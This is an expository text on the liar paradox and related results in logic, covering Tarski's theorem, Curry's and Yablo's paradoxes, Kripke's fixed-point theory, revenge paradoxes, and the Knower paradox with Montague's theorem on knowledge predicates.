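Suppose a formula T(x) of arithmetic applies to exactly the code numbers of the true sentences of arithmetic. Then "not T(x)" is also a formula of arithmetic, so the diagonal lemma gives a sentence M of arithmetic for which "M if and only if not T(⌜M⌝)" is provable in arithmetic. The theorems of arithmetic are true, so M is true if and only if T does not apply to its code number. But by our supposition, M is true if and only if T does apply to its code number. This is a contradiction, so there is no such formula T(x).

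This proof refutes an assumption in the ordinary way. Quine's example is a barber who shaves exactly those men in his village who do not shave themselves. He would shave himself if and only if he did not, so no village has such a barber. Similarly, we can conclude that there is no such formula T(x). But English already has the word "true", so we cannot conclude that the word does not exist. Quine calls a paradox of this kind an antinomy. It produces a contradiction by accepted ways of reasoning, and we have to revise or avoid one of them.

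The same difficulty arises if we add Tr to arithmetic as a new predicate and accept every instance of schema T, including those for sentences that contain Tr. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008) formulates Tarski's theorem as the claim that any such theory is inconsistent.

Tarski called a language semantically closed if it contains names for its own sentences and a word "true" that applies to them, and if its speakers can assert every instance of schema T. He concluded that every semantically closed language in which the ordinary laws of logic hold is inconsistent. He hesitated to say this of English, because we have no exact rules for what counts as an English sentence, and still less for which sentences we may assert. He guessed only that an exactly specified language as close as possible to English would be inconsistent.

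### Curry's paradox

One might suspect the word "not", since the liar denies something of itself. The logician Haskell Curry found a paradox that does without it. Apply the diagonal lemma to the formula "if Tr(x), then Santa Claus exists". This gives a sentence C for which

C if and only if (if Tr(⌜C⌝), then Santa Claus exists).

1. Suppose Tr(⌜C⌝).
2. C. (release, from 1)
3. If Tr(⌜C⌝), then Santa Claus exists. (diagonal lemma, from 2)
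4. Santa Claus exists. (modus ponens, from 1 and 3)
5. If Tr(⌜C⌝), then Santa Claus exists. (conditional proof, from 1–4)
6. C. (diagonal lemma, from 5)
7. Tr(⌜C⌝). (capture, from 6)
8. Santa Claus exists. (modus ponens, from 5 and 7)

Modus ponens is the step from A and "if A, then B" to B. Conditional proof lets us assert "if A, then B" once we have derived B from the supposition A. The derivation uses neither excluded middle nor explosion, and it works for any sentence in place of "Santa Claus exists". McGee's sentence about the number of stars is similar to Curry's but uses "if and only if" instead of "if".

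In classical logic, Curry's paradox still involves negation implicitly, because "if A, then B" is equivalent to "not A, or B". But we can also define "not A" as "if A, then 0=1", which makes the liar a special case of Curry's paradox. A logician who blames negation for the liar therefore needs a separate explanation of Curry's paradox in any logic where "if" does not reduce to "not" and "or".

### Whether the liar confuses a sentence with its name

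In lines 3 and 7 of the liar derivation, we use L on its own, as a sentence. In lines 1 to 10, its name ⌜L⌝ occurs only after Tr, where the grammar requires a name, and no sentence occurs there.

Schema T lets us pass from mention to use (release) and from use to mention (capture). The diagonal lemma, which is provable in arithmetic, also lets us pass between them. None of these steps replaces anything inside a quotation. If the corner marks still seem suspicious, we can instead write n for L's code number, which does not resemble L at all. The lemma then reads "L if and only if not Tr(n)", and the contradiction reads "Tr(n) and not Tr(n)". Curry's derivation also replaces nothing inside a quotation, and it can be rewritten with code numbers in the same way.

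Tarski's version with the page replaces one name of a sentence with another. But the name he replaces is the subject of "is not true" and is outside any quotation marks, so the substitution is as legitimate as replacing "the first sentence on the blackboard" with another name for that sentence.

The liar is therefore not a confusion of a sentence with its quotation. Tradition credits both the liar and the puzzle of the hooded man to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC. In the second puzzle, you know who your father is and the hooded man is your father, yet you do not know who the hooded man is. Strict quotation blocks the step of replacing "your father" with "the hooded man", as it blocked a step in the arguments about Venus and Fermat's Last Theorem and in Tarski's paradox without the word "true", but the liar has no such step.

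Quotation limits self-reference in one way: no sentence can contain its own quotation, because the quotation would be longer than the sentence. Nor can a sentence contain its own numeral in our coding, which uses two digits for every sign. If quoting were our only way to speak about sentences, every sentence with the word "true" would be about shorter ones. We could settle the truth of the shortest sentences first and work upwards, and there would be no liar sentence. The critics of "this sentence" are right to this extent. But we can also describe sentences by their place or their construction, and we can generalise about them. We need to generalise to say "Everything that follows from this theory is true", and being able to say such things was the main reason for having a truth predicate.

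### Whether self-reference is to blame

Many self-referential sentences are harmless. "This sentence is not in Italian" is true, "This sentence contains four words" is false, and the sentence about its own even code number is also false. Even "This sentence is true" leads to no contradiction, though nothing seems to settle whether it is true. Banning self-reference would also ban part of arithmetic, since d is only a function on numbers. The philosopher Saul Kripke, whom Heck quotes, called self-referential sentences "as incontestably legitimate as arithmetic itself".

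A ban on sentences that refer to themselves would also miss some paradoxes. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Max says "Agnes' claim is true" and Agnes says "Max's claim is not true". Neither sentence refers to itself, but Max's claim is true if and only if Agnes's is, and hers is true if and only if his is not. The fourteenth-century philosopher Jean Buridan used the pair "God exists" and "None of the sentences in this pair is true" to prove the existence of God. If "God exists" is false, the second sentence is true if and only if it is not true, so the only consistent option is that "God exists" is true.

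If Max had talked about the weather instead, Agnes's remark would have been harmless, so its wording alone does not make it paradoxical. Likewise, "It is raining, and this sentence is false" is false on a sunny day but becomes paradoxical when it rains. The philosopher Charles Parsons imagined someone writing "The only sentence on the blackboard in room 101 is not true" on a blackboard that happens to be in room 101. A rule of grammar that excluded all such sentences would have to take account of facts outside the sentences, such as the weather or the number of the room.

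Stephen Yablo published a paradox in 1985 that seems to involve no circle at all. It consists of an infinite list of sentences:

S₁: For every k greater than 1, Sₖ is not true.

S₂: For every k greater than 2, Sₖ is not true.

S₃: For every k greater than 3, Sₖ is not true.

The list continues in this way without end. Suppose that some sentence in it, Sₙ, is true. Then no later sentence is true, so neither Sₙ₊₁ nor any sentence after it is true. But Sₙ₊₁ claims only that no sentence after it is true, so it is true, which is a contradiction. So no sentence in the list is true. But then no sentence after S₁ is true, as S₁ claims, so S₁ is true, which is again a contradiction.

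The list has to be infinite. If it stopped at S₃, there would be no later sentences, so S₃ would be trivially true and the other two would be false.

Graham Priest objected in 1997 that the list is circular after all. To write it down in arithmetic, we need a single formula Y(x) that generates every sentence in it. Y(x) means roughly "no number greater than x satisfies this formula", and we obtain it from a version of the diagonal lemma. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy grants this but doubts that the circularity explains the paradox, because every formula with one variable is circular in the same sense and most are harmless. Roy Cook avoids the formula by using infinitely long sentences of the form "S₂ is false and S₃ is false and S₄ is false and …".

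Priest had anticipated this kind of reply. He argued that no finite reasoner can work through infinitely many separate proofs, so we know that every sentence in the list is untrue only because one proof covers all the cases. This fits well with Jeffrey Ketland's result that, in first-order arithmetic, the separate equivalences for S₁, S₂, S₃ and so on are consistent, even together with a general principle about which numbers satisfy Y(x). To derive a contradiction, we need a single statement that covers the whole list, or a rule that lets us draw a conclusion from infinitely many premises.

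Priest seems right about how people prove the contradiction, but it does not follow that any sentence in Yablo's list refers to itself, since each is only about later ones. Leitgeb (2002), in *What Is a Self-Referential Sentence?*, remarks that the two sides have argued about which sentences are self-referential but not about what the term means. On either view, self-reference is a poor explanation of paradox. If Yablo's list is circular, it is circular in a sense that also covers harmless formulas, and if it is not, paradoxes can arise without circularity.

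In the liar, Max and Agnes's exchange and Yablo's list alike, if we ask what each sentence is about, and then what those sentences are about, we never reach one about something other than truth. Logicians study this by drawing an arrow from each sentence to every sentence it refers to. The liar has an arrow back to itself, Max's and Agnes's sentences form a circle of two, and the arrows in Yablo's list run forward without end. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many researchers suspect that every pattern of arrows that allows a paradox contains either a circle or something like Yablo's list. Michał Walicki confirmed this in 2019 for some classes of infinite patterns, but the general question is still open.

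## Tarski's hierarchy and the theories with a single truth predicate

Tarski avoided the liar by defining truth only for languages that have no truth predicate of their own. He gave each definition in a richer metalanguage. English seems to have just one word "true", which we also apply to statements that contain it. A theory that allows this has to deal with the liar in some other way.

### Satisfaction

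By one of the compositional axioms described earlier, "for all x, F(x)" is true if and only if every sentence obtained by replacing x in F(x) with a numeral is true. This works for numbers because every number has a numeral. But most stones have no names, and removing "for all x" from a sentence about stones leaves an expression with a free variable, which is neither true nor false. Tarski therefore began with satisfaction, a relation between objects and expressions with variables. For example, 4 satisfies "x is even" and 5 does not.

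Consider a toy language about three stones, which weigh one, two and three kilograms. It has no names for them, only the variables x and y, the phrase "is heavier than", and the words "not", "and", "for all" and "for some". An assignment pairs each variable with a stone, so there are nine assignments. We define satisfaction as follows:

- An assignment satisfies "x is heavier than y" if and only if the stone it pairs with x is heavier than the stone it pairs with y. (The clause for "y is heavier than x" is similar.)
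- An assignment satisfies "not A" if and only if it does not satisfy A.
- An assignment satisfies "A and B" if and only if it satisfies A and it satisfies B.
- An assignment satisfies "for all x, A" if and only if A is satisfied however we change the stone paired with x. For "for some x, A", one such choice is enough, and the original stone counts as a choice. (The clauses for y are similar.)

A sentence is true if and only if every assignment satisfies it. In each clause we mention an expression of the toy language on the left and use words of the metalanguage on the right, as in an instance of schema T.

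Let us evaluate "for some x, for all y, not y is heavier than x". Take any assignment.

1. It satisfies the sentence if and only if we can pair x with a stone so that "for all y, not y is heavier than x" is satisfied.
2. The one-kilogram stone does not work, because we can pair y with the two-kilogram stone, which is heavier.
3. The two-kilogram stone does not work either, because we can pair y with the three-kilogram stone.
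4. The three-kilogram stone works. Whichever stone we pair with y, it is not heavier.
5. So the assignment satisfies the sentence. Since we could have started with any assignment, the sentence is true.

Tarski's clauses define satisfaction for longer expressions in terms of shorter ones. With some set theory, we can turn them into an ordinary definition that does not presuppose the word "satisfies". For arithmetic, such a definition needs more than arithmetic, since arithmetic cannot define its own truth. Kripke (1975), in *Outline of a Theory of Truth*, complained that most of Tarski's rivals had nothing comparable, and that they took truth as undefined and offered suggestions instead of precisely described languages.

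### Indices on "true"

We can repeat Tarski's procedure. Let the base language, which has no truth predicate, have level 0, and let Tr₀ apply to its true sentences. Adding Tr₀ to the base language gives the language of level 1, whose true sentences we call Tr₁, and so on. In general, Trₙ applies to the true sentences of level n, and the language of level n+1 contains the language of level n together with Trₙ. Schema T holds for each predicate within its range:

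Trₙ(⌜A⌝) if and only if A, for every sentence A of level n.

Now take "It is true that 'snow is white' is true". If we read both occurrences of "true" as predicates, it becomes

Tr₁(⌜Tr₀(⌜snow is white⌝)⌝).

The inner predicate can have the index 0 because "snow is white" contains no truth predicate. The outer one needs at least the index 1, because it applies to a sentence that contains Tr₀. (If we read "it is true that" as the operator, we need only one predicate, as in "It is true that Tr₀(⌜snow is white⌝)".)

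The liar also needs an index. For any n, the diagonal lemma gives a sentence Lₙ for which

Lₙ if and only if not Trₙ(⌜Lₙ⌝).

1. Lₙ contains Trₙ, so it belongs to level n+1 and not to level n.
2. Trₙ applies only to sentences of level n. So not Trₙ(⌜Lₙ⌝).
3. Lₙ. (diagonal lemma, from 2)
4. Trₙ₊₁(⌜Lₙ⌝). (schema T for level n+1, from 3)

Lines 2 and 4 would contradict each other if the two predicates were the same. Instead, Lₙ is untrue at level n but true at level n+1. The earlier derivation of a contradiction fails because capture leads from Lₙ to Trₙ₊₁(⌜Lₙ⌝), not to Trₙ(⌜Lₙ⌝).

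This version of the hierarchy does not ban self-reference. Kripke stresses that Tarski's approach contains no such ban, only theorems about what a classical language can define. *A new defense of Tarski's solution to the liar paradox* (Sher 2022) describes a stricter version, in which a language has no names for its own expressions and liar sentences are ill-formed.

### Nixon and Dean

Kripke's main objection is that speakers do not know which index to use. Suppose that John Dean, the White House counsel, says during the Watergate scandal:

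All of Nixon's utterances about Watergate are false.

If "false" means "has a true negation", it needs an index too. Dean's index must be higher than any that Nixon used. But Nixon may have said, without Dean hearing it, that an aide told the truth in calling somebody else a liar. If Dean picks too low an index, his remark does not cover everything he meant it to.

Choosing a very high index does not always help. Suppose Nixon says:

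Everything Dean says about Watergate is false.

Each man means to include the other's remark. But a remark can cover another only if its index is higher, and Dean's and Nixon's indices can't each be higher than the other. Yet we can often tell who is right. If Dean has made some other true statement about Watergate, Nixon's remark is false, whatever we think of Dean's remark about Nixon. If, in addition, everything else Nixon said about Watergate is false, Dean's remark is true.

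Kripke concludes that a statement should find its own level, depending on what other people have actually said. This means that ordinary statements can turn out to be paradoxical. He illustrates this with a story about Bertrand Russell and G. E. Moore. Russell asked Moore whether he always told the truth, and Moore said no. Russell thought this was the only falsehood Moore had ever produced. But if everything else Moore said was true, his answer was paradoxical rather than false. Fixed indices would have protected Moore from this risk, but they would also have prevented him from talking about all his statements at once.

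The hierarchy also has no way to speak of all truths. In "for some n, Trₙ(x)", the letter n is part of the predicate's name, so a quantifier cannot bind it. If we change the grammar and write Tr(n, x) for "x is true at level n", with n as an ordinary variable, the diagonal lemma gives a sentence L* that is equivalent to "L* is not true at any level". If L* belongs to one of the levels, we get a contradiction. If L* holds, it is true at that level, so it does not hold. If it does not hold, it is true at some level, so it holds. If L* belongs to none of the levels, it is not true at any of them, so it holds, and "true at some level" does not cover all truths.

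Defenders of the hierarchy therefore have to say that no predicate means "true at some level", and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, every hierarchical view has trouble explaining why there is no such predicate. This is a serious loss, because we wanted a truth predicate mainly to generalise. Even to say that every sentence in the series "Snow is white", "'Snow is white' is true", and so on is true, we need a predicate at a level above all the finite ones. Kripke complained in 1975 that nobody had properly defined such levels.

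### Defences of the levels

Critics call the hierarchy ad hoc because Tarski's only reason for it was to avoid paradox. Sher offers an independent reason. We need a concept of truth because we can be wrong about the world. To apply it, we need a thought about the world, a standpoint from which we can consider both the thought and the world, and a standard of correctness. Someone who says that "snow is white" is true has all three. The liar sentence involves no thought about the world and no standpoint outside the sentence. "This sentence is true" fails for the same reasons although it leads to no contradiction, which suggests that Sher did not simply tailor these requirements to the paradoxes.

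This is a good answer to the charge of being ad hoc, but it does not single out Tarski's solution. Sher herself says the same principle supports Kripke's. The principle gives us a reason to settle whether snow is white before we settle whether "snow is white" is true, but not a reason to use a new truth predicate each time.

Kashtan (2017), in *An Observation about Truth*, considers a different objection, that if every language has its own definition of truth, there is no single concept that they all define. He replies that the definitions are united by Tarski's test, which requires each one to imply every instance of schema T. The test must then apply to all languages, but on Tarski's view there is no universal language in which to state it. Kashtan tries to solve this problem with a special form of generality, which he develops from a study of words like "I".

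Charles Parsons, Tyler Burge and Michael Glanzberg, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls contextualists, keep something like Tarski's levels but let the context set them. Suppose we decide that "This sentence does not express a true proposition" expresses no proposition. Then it does not express a true one. But that is what the sentence seems to claim, so it seems to be true after all. Contextualists think that both steps are sound and that the context changes between them.

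In Burge's version, the index of "true" depends on the context, and we interpret speakers as using an index that makes sense of the conversation. The liar with index i is not true at level i but is true at a higher level, as in the proof about Lₙ. Burge can also use Kripke's construction to let each predicate apply to many sentences that contain it, so Nixon and Dean could both speak at the same level.

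Parsons and Glanzberg attribute the change to a hidden quantifier. To call a sentence true is to say that there is a true proposition it expresses. The range of "there is" can vary, just as "Everyone is here" usually means everyone who was invited. At first, the range includes no proposition for the liar sentence to express. Once we reflect on this, the range grows to include one.

One objection to contextualism is that the convenience of a hidden index in "true" does not show that English has one. Another is that contextualists must deny that we can speak of all contexts at once, because otherwise "This sentence is not true in any context" would bring the paradox back. Glanzberg accepts that no quantifier ranges over absolutely everything. Lorenzo Rossi argued in 2023 that contextualists can mostly avoid this conclusion.

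### Kripke's construction

A classical predicate divides all objects into those it applies to and those it does not. *The Central Theorems of Kripke's Theory of Truth* explains why no such division works for "true". Whatever set of sentences we choose for Tr to apply to, it will differ from the set of sentences that are then true, because the liar sentence L is false if it is in the set and true if it is not.

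Kripke therefore left Tr undefined for some sentences. At each stage of his construction, Tr has an extension, which contains the sentences it is true of, and an anti-extension, which contains those it is false of. Some sentences may be in neither. We evaluate longer sentences by rules due to the logician Stephen Kleene:

- "Not A" is true if A is false, false if A is true, and otherwise undefined.
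- "A or B" is true if at least one part is true, false if both are false, and otherwise undefined.
- "For all x, F(x)" is true if F(x) is true of everything, false if it is false of at least one thing, and otherwise undefined.

For example, "Snow is white or L" is true, whatever happens to L.

Here are five sentences, with numbers as their names:

(1) Snow is white.

(2) Sentence (1) is true.

(3) Sentence (2) is true.

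(4) Sentence (4) is not true.

(5) Sentence (5) is true.

At stage 0, the extension and the anti-extension are both empty. Sentence (1) is true, because it does not contain Tr, and the others are undefined. For stage 1, we put every sentence that was true at stage 0 into the extension, and every false sentence and every object that is not a sentence into the anti-extension. Sentence (1) is now in the extension, so (2) is true. For stage 2, we do the same with the results of stage 1, so (2) enters the extension and (3) becomes true. At stage 3, (3) enters the extension, but none of the five verdicts changes.

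| Sentence | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 and later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1) Snow is white | True | True | True | True |
| (2) Sentence (1) is true | Undefined | True | True | True |
| (3) Sentence (2) is true | Undefined | Undefined | True | True |
| (4) The liar | Undefined | Undefined | Undefined | Undefined |
| (5) "This sentence is true" | Undefined | Undefined | Undefined | Undefined |

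Sentences (4) and (5) never get a truth value. Sentence (4) can be true at a stage only if it is in the anti-extension, which means it was false at an earlier stage, and it can be false only if it was true earlier. Sentence (5) can be true only if it was true earlier, and false only if it was false earlier. So neither sentence has a first stage at which it gets a value.

Kleene's rules also ensure that a sentence's value never changes once it is settled. A sentence gets a value only if the values already settled determine it, so settling more of them cannot change the result. A further stage combines the results of all the finite stages, and the process continues from there as before. It must end, because we eventually run out of new sentences to decide. It ends at a fixed point, where the sentences in the extension of Tr are exactly the true sentences of the language. A and Tr(⌜A⌝) then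 have the same status for every sentence A, including sentences that contain Tr.

Kripke calls a sentence grounded if it has a truth value at this fixed point. (4) and (5) are both ungrounded, but (5) has a truth value at some other fixed points. If we put (5) into the extension at the start, it is true at stage 0, so it stays in the extension, and the process ends at a fixed point where (5) is true. We could equally well have made it false. No fixed point gives (4) a value, because (4) would then have the same value as the claim that it is true, and (4) is the negation of that claim. Kripke calls such sentences paradoxical, and his distinction explains why giving (5) a truth value seems arbitrary, while giving (4) one seems impossible.

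Nixon's and Dean's statements no longer need indices. Suppose their other statements about Watergate do not contain "true" or "false", and that Dean's is true and all of Nixon's are false. These statements get their truth values at stage 0. At stage 1, Nixon's remark that everything Dean says is false is itself false, because Dean's other statement is true. At stage 2, all of Nixon's statements count as false, so Dean's remark about them is true. If the two men had said other things, their remarks might have received truth values later or not at all.

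We can also recover Tarski's finite levels. Tr₀(x) means "Tr(x), and x does not contain Tr". We define Tr₁ by restricting Tr in the same way to sentences whose only truth predicate is Tr₀, and so on. Every language in the finite hierarchy is then part of the language at the fixed point, so speakers can express in Kripke's language whatever they could express in those languages, without having to choose an index.

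### What each theory gives up

Kripke's construction gives up excluded middle. At the fixed point, L and "not L" are both undefined, so "L or not L" is undefined too. The conditional "if L, then L", read as "not L, or L", is not true for the same reason, and neither is the instance of schema T for L. Capture and release still hold as rules, since A is true if and only if Tr(⌜A⌝) is.

Kripke did not consider this a change of logic. In his view, a sentence that fails to express a proposition has no truth value, and conventions for handling such sentences do not affect the laws for those that do express one. He compared them to conventions for terms that fail to name a number, which nobody would call a change in arithmetic. He also considered other rules for gaps, including Bas van Fraassen's supervaluation rules, on which a sentence is true if it is true in the ordinary sense however we fill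 the gaps. "L or not L" is then true, although neither part is.

Hartry Field also gives up excluded middle, but he adds a new conditional for which "if A, then A" and every instance of schema T hold. Curry's paradox needs only capture, release, modus ponens and conditional proof, so a theory that keeps the first three must restrict conditional proof. Field published the main version of his theory in 2008 and was still revising it in 2026. It is closer than Kripke's to how we ordinarily reason about truth, but much more complicated.

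Graham Priest accepts the argument up to the contradiction. He holds that L is both true and not true, and he keeps excluded middle but rejects explosion. Where Kripke leaves a gap between the extension and the anti-extension, we can let the two overlap, as long as every sentence is in at least one of them. A sentence in the overlap is a glut. The earlier proof of 1+1=3 from L and "not L" then fails at its last step. "L or 1+1=3" is true because L is, and "not L" is also true, but 1+1=3 is only false. So we have to give up the common inference from "A or B" and "not A" to B. Curry's paradox needs separate treatment, because it proves its absurd conclusion without going through a contradiction.

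Other logicians blame the way we combine steps. In the first half of the liar derivation, we use the supposition Tr(⌜L⌝) twice, once to infer L and once as half of the contradiction. On the noncontractive approach, a conclusion that follows from a premise used twice need not follow from the premise used once. On one nontransitive approach, every classically valid argument remains valid, but we cannot always chain arguments together. B may follow from A, and C from B, without C following from A. Long proofs depend on chaining, but it fails only where the special rules for truth are involved, so proofs in ordinary mathematics are unaffected.

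Gupta and Belnap keep classical logic and treat the instances of schema T as partial definitions, as Tarski did, but accept that together they make a circular definition. We start with any guess at the extension of Tr, count everything outside it as not true, and see which sentences are true on that guess. These form the next guess, and so on. If we start by guessing that nothing is true, the five sentences behave as follows:

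| Sentence | Guess 0 | Guess 1 | Guess 2 | Guess 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1) Snow is white | True | True | True | True |
| (2) Sentence (1) is true | False | True | True | True |
| (3) Sentence (2) is true | False | False | True | True |
| (4) The liar | True | False | True | False |
| (5) "This sentence is true" | False | False | False | False |

Unlike Kripke's stages, later guesses can reverse earlier verdicts. This corrects the initial mistakes about (2) and (3), but it also makes the liar alternate for ever. Sentence (5) stays false here only because of the first guess, and would have stayed true if we had guessed that it was true. The revision theory gives no stable verdict on the liar, but it describes quite well what happens to someone who tries to work out whether the liar is true.

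### Classical theories that keep part of the schema

We can also keep classical logic and give up some instances of schema T. Halbach (2009) keeps the instances for all sentences in which Tr does not occur under an odd number of negations, including those without Tr. Jared Warren suggested in 2024 that paradoxical sentences are not instances of schema T, just as questions and commands are not instances of laws of logic.

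Harvey Friedman and Michael Sheard extended the compositional axioms to sentences that contain Tr. Their theory FS also lets us infer Tr(⌜A⌝) once we have proved A, and A once we have proved Tr(⌜A⌝). These rules are weaker than capture and release because they do not apply to suppositions. McGee showed in 1985 that, for a certain formula B(x), FS proves B(0), B(1), B(2) and so on for every number, but also proves that B(x) does not hold for every number. No two theorems of FS contradict each other, but the theory cannot be true of the ordinary natural numbers.

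Solomon Feferman's theory KF describes Kripke's fixed points in classical logic. It avoids this problem by giving up the axiom that "not A" is true if and only if A is not true. KF by itself settles nothing about the liar, and we can consistently add either half of schema T as a conditional, but not both:

- If we add "if Tr(⌜A⌝), then A", we can prove L and also prove that L is not true.
- If we add "if A, then Tr(⌜A⌝)", we can prove "not L" and also prove that L is true.

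In the first case, anyone who accepts the theory has to assert L and also say that L is not true. In the second, they have to call a sentence true and also deny it. Both are awkward for anyone who wants to say that everything that follows from the theory is true.

Some recent classical theories, including one published by Kentaro Fujimoto and Halbach in 2024, add a predicate D, "is determinate", for sentences about which truth is well behaved. These theories prove that the liar is not determinate, which KF cannot do. But William Reinhardt and, more recently, Andrew Bacon found a general limit. Suppose a theory proves, for every sentence A, that if D(⌜A⌝), then Tr(⌜A⌝) if and only if A. Take a sentence E equivalent to "E is not determinate, or E is not true".

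1. Suppose E is determinate. Then E holds if and only if E is not true.
2. By the principle about D, E is true if and only if E holds. So E is true if and only if it is not true, which is a contradiction.
3. So E is not determinate.
4. Therefore E holds, since its first half does.

The theory thus proves a sentence and also proves that this sentence is not determinate. Whatever D means, someone who accepts the theory cannot assert all its theorems and still assert only determinate sentences.

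### Revenge paradoxes

The reasoning about E is an example of a revenge paradox. A theory introduces some notion to explain what is wrong with the liar, and we use that notion to construct a new liar. We met the simplest case earlier, when a reply that seemed to work for "This sentence is false" failed for "This sentence is not true." Other theories invite new liars of the same kind:

| Theory | Notion used to describe the liar or ordinary sentences | New sentence |
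|---|---|---|
| Tarski's hierarchy | True at some level | This sentence is not true at any level |
| Contextualism | True in some context | This sentence is not true in any context |
| Gaps | Determinately true | This sentence is not determinately true |
| Gluts | Just true, and not also false | This sentence is not just true |
| Revision theory | Stably true | This sentence is not stably true |

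In Kripke's construction the liar sentence L never becomes true, but "L is not true" is not true at the fixed point either, because it is equivalent to L. Saying in the same language that L is neither true nor false does not help. In this theory we can exchange A and Tr(⌜A⌝) anywhere, so "L is not true" is also equivalent to "L is true". By the same reasoning, "'Not L' is not true" is equivalent to "'Not L' is true". So "neither L nor its negation is true" is equivalent to "both L and its negation are true". Someone who believes in truth-value gaps must therefore reject both claims without asserting the negation of either.

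Believers in gluts can accept that L is both true and false, but they have trouble saying that an ordinary sentence such as "Snow is white" is true and not also false. For that they need a notion of being just true. Priest can call "This sentence is not just true" another glut, but then a sentence can be both just true and not just true, so calling a sentence just true does not rule out its also being false.

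Philosophers disagree about how much this matters. Terence Parsons and Soames have in effect argued that the liar's failure to be true is a further fact, which the truth predicate does not need to express. Field introduces infinitely many operators, each a stronger version of "determinately". We can use the first to describe the liar, a stronger one to describe the new liar made from the first, and so on without end. This avoids a contradiction, but we cannot describe every defective sentence with a single operator, a difficulty much like the old one about "true at some level". Julien Murzi and Rossi argued in 2020 that the problem is general, and that the main non-classical theories can characterise neither the paradoxical sentences nor the unparadoxical ones. Murzi and Chris Scambler surveyed the debate in 2026.

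Kripke did not claim to have a universal language. He described his construction in a metalanguage that contains set theory and has no truth-value gaps, and there he could say that the liar is not true. He wrote that "the ghost of the Tarski hierarchy is still with us." He found it acceptable that words such as "grounded" and "paradoxical" belong to the metalanguage, because ordinary speakers do not have these notions until they reflect on how truth works. This is a reasonable defence of his theory as an account of everyday talk. Nixon and Dean can contradict each other without choosing indices, and only someone who wants to describe the whole construction needs the metalanguage.

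## Belief and knowledge as predicates of quoted sentences

The predicate Bel applies to quotation names of sentences, just as Tr does, and this kept Mary's beliefs about the morning star separate from what other people know about Venus. Tr leads to the liar paradox because it obeys both capture and release. Knowledge obeys only release, and belief obeys neither, since Mary can believe falsehoods and fail to believe truths. Belief and knowledge still lead to paradox under assumptions that AI researchers have often made about ideal reasoners.

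### An operator or a predicate

A program that keeps track of what Mary knows can treat "know" in two ways. In modal logic, "Mary knows that" is an operator like "it is true that", and is followed by a sentence in use, as in Know A. We can leave out Mary's name while she is the only knower. Alternatively, Know can be a predicate like Tr, applied to a quoted sentence, as in Know(⌜A⌝). *Possible Worlds Semantics and the Liar* calls these the indirect-discourse and direct-discourse approaches.

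Both the operator and the predicate can express that Mary knows that snow is white, and both can be nested. The operator needs special rules for identity, because the sentence after it is used rather than quoted, and the ordinary rules would allow the substitution that caused trouble in the Venus example. As with truth, only the predicate lets us generalise directly. "Everything Mary knows is true" becomes "for every x, if Know(x), then Tr(x)", and "Mary has a false belief" becomes "for some x, Bel(x) and not Tr(x)".

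The computer scientist Donald Perlis (1985), in *Languages with Self-Reference I*, argued that intelligent programs need such general statements. Suppose a program concludes that Tweety can fly because she is a bird, and then learns that she cannot. Some systems delete the old conclusion, so the program has no record of its mistake. To reason about the mistake, it must be able to name the sentence it used to believe and call it false. Perlis also rejected a hierarchy of levels for this purpose, for much the same reason as Kripke. Someone who says that John has a false belief need not know the belief's level.

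We can also use names of sentences to say that Alice knows Bill's telephone number. This means that there is a string of digits x such that Alice knows the sentence formed by writing x in front of "is Bill's number". x must be a string of digits because otherwise it could be the words "Bill's number", and Alice would count as knowing the number merely because she knows that Bill's number is Bill's number. This requirement supplies the kind of connection that was missing when Ralph believed the shortest spy to be a spy.

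### The Knower paradox

If Mary knew the sentence "Mary does not know this sentence," it would be true, because nobody can know a falsehood, and so she would not know it. Therefore she does not know it, and the sentence is true. We have proved a truth that Mary cannot know. This is only a limit on her knowledge, but we get a contradiction if we also assume that she can follow the proof.

Kaplan and Montague (1960), in *A paradox regained*, arrived at this paradox, the Knower, from the puzzle of a teacher who announces a surprise examination. It needs three premises, for all sentences A and B:

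- Factivity: if Know(⌜A⌝), then A.
- Known factivity: Know(⌜if Know(⌜A⌝), then A⌝).
- Closure: if B follows from A by logic and elementary arithmetic, and Know(⌜A⌝), then Know(⌜B⌝).

The diagonal lemma gives a sentence U for which

U if and only if not Know(⌜U⌝).

1. Suppose Know(⌜U⌝).
2. U. (factivity, from 1)
3. Not Know(⌜U⌝). (diagonal lemma, from 2)
4. Not Know(⌜U⌝), without any supposition. (1 led to its own denial)
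5. U. (diagonal lemma, from 4)
6. Know(⌜if Know(⌜U⌝), then U⌝). (known factivity)
7. Know(⌜U⌝). (closure, from 6, since lines 1 to 5 derive U from the sentence Mary knows in line 6)

Lines 4 and 7 contradict each other. Kaplan and Montague's own sentence was closer to "Mary knows that this sentence is false", which leads to a contradiction in much the same way.

Real people do not know all the consequences of what they know, so closure is false of them. But rejecting closure in general is not enough to resolve the paradox, because Mary needs to make only one five-line inference. The derivation replaces nothing inside a quotation, and the paradox, like the liar, still arises when every quotation mark is in place.

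### Montague's and Thomason's theorems

In 1963 the logician Richard Montague proved a result with fewer assumptions about the knower. Perlis (1988), in *Languages with Self-Reference II*, states it for knowledge. Take any first-order theory with enough arithmetic for the diagonal lemma, and suppose that:

- for every sentence A, the theory proves "if Know(⌜A⌝), then A";
- whenever the theory proves A, it also proves Know(⌜A⌝).

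Then the theory is inconsistent. Lines 1 to 5 above use only the first assumption, so the theory proves U. By the second assumption, which logicians call necessitation, it also proves Know(⌜U⌝), which contradicts line 4. The theorem doesn't assume that Mary draws inferences or that she knows what she knows.

Montague was interested in necessity, for which both assumptions are hard to give up, because whatever is necessary is true and the theorems of logic and arithmetic seem to be necessary. He concluded that if necessity is a predicate of sentences, "virtually all of modal logic, even the weak system S1, must be sacrificed" (quoted in Grim 1993, *Operators in the Paradox of the Knower*). Many logicians took this as a decisive reason to prefer operators to predicates.

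The corresponding logic with an operator, the modal system S5, is consistent. It has the axiom "if Know A, then A", the rule of necessitation, and axioms under which Mary draws all simple inferences and knows when she doesn't know something. We can prove its consistency by deleting the word "Know" everywhere. Each axiom becomes a triviality such as "if A, then A", and each rule becomes a valid one, so a proof of a contradiction in S5 would turn into a proof of one in ordinary logic.

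Deleting "Know" treats knowledge as truth, which is harmless when "Know" is an operator, because "it is true that A" is equivalent to A. If "Know" is a predicate, however, we would have to replace Know(⌜A⌝) with A for every sentence A, including U, and this would require the truth predicate that Tarski's theorem rules out. S5 has no diagonal lemma to produce a sentence like U.

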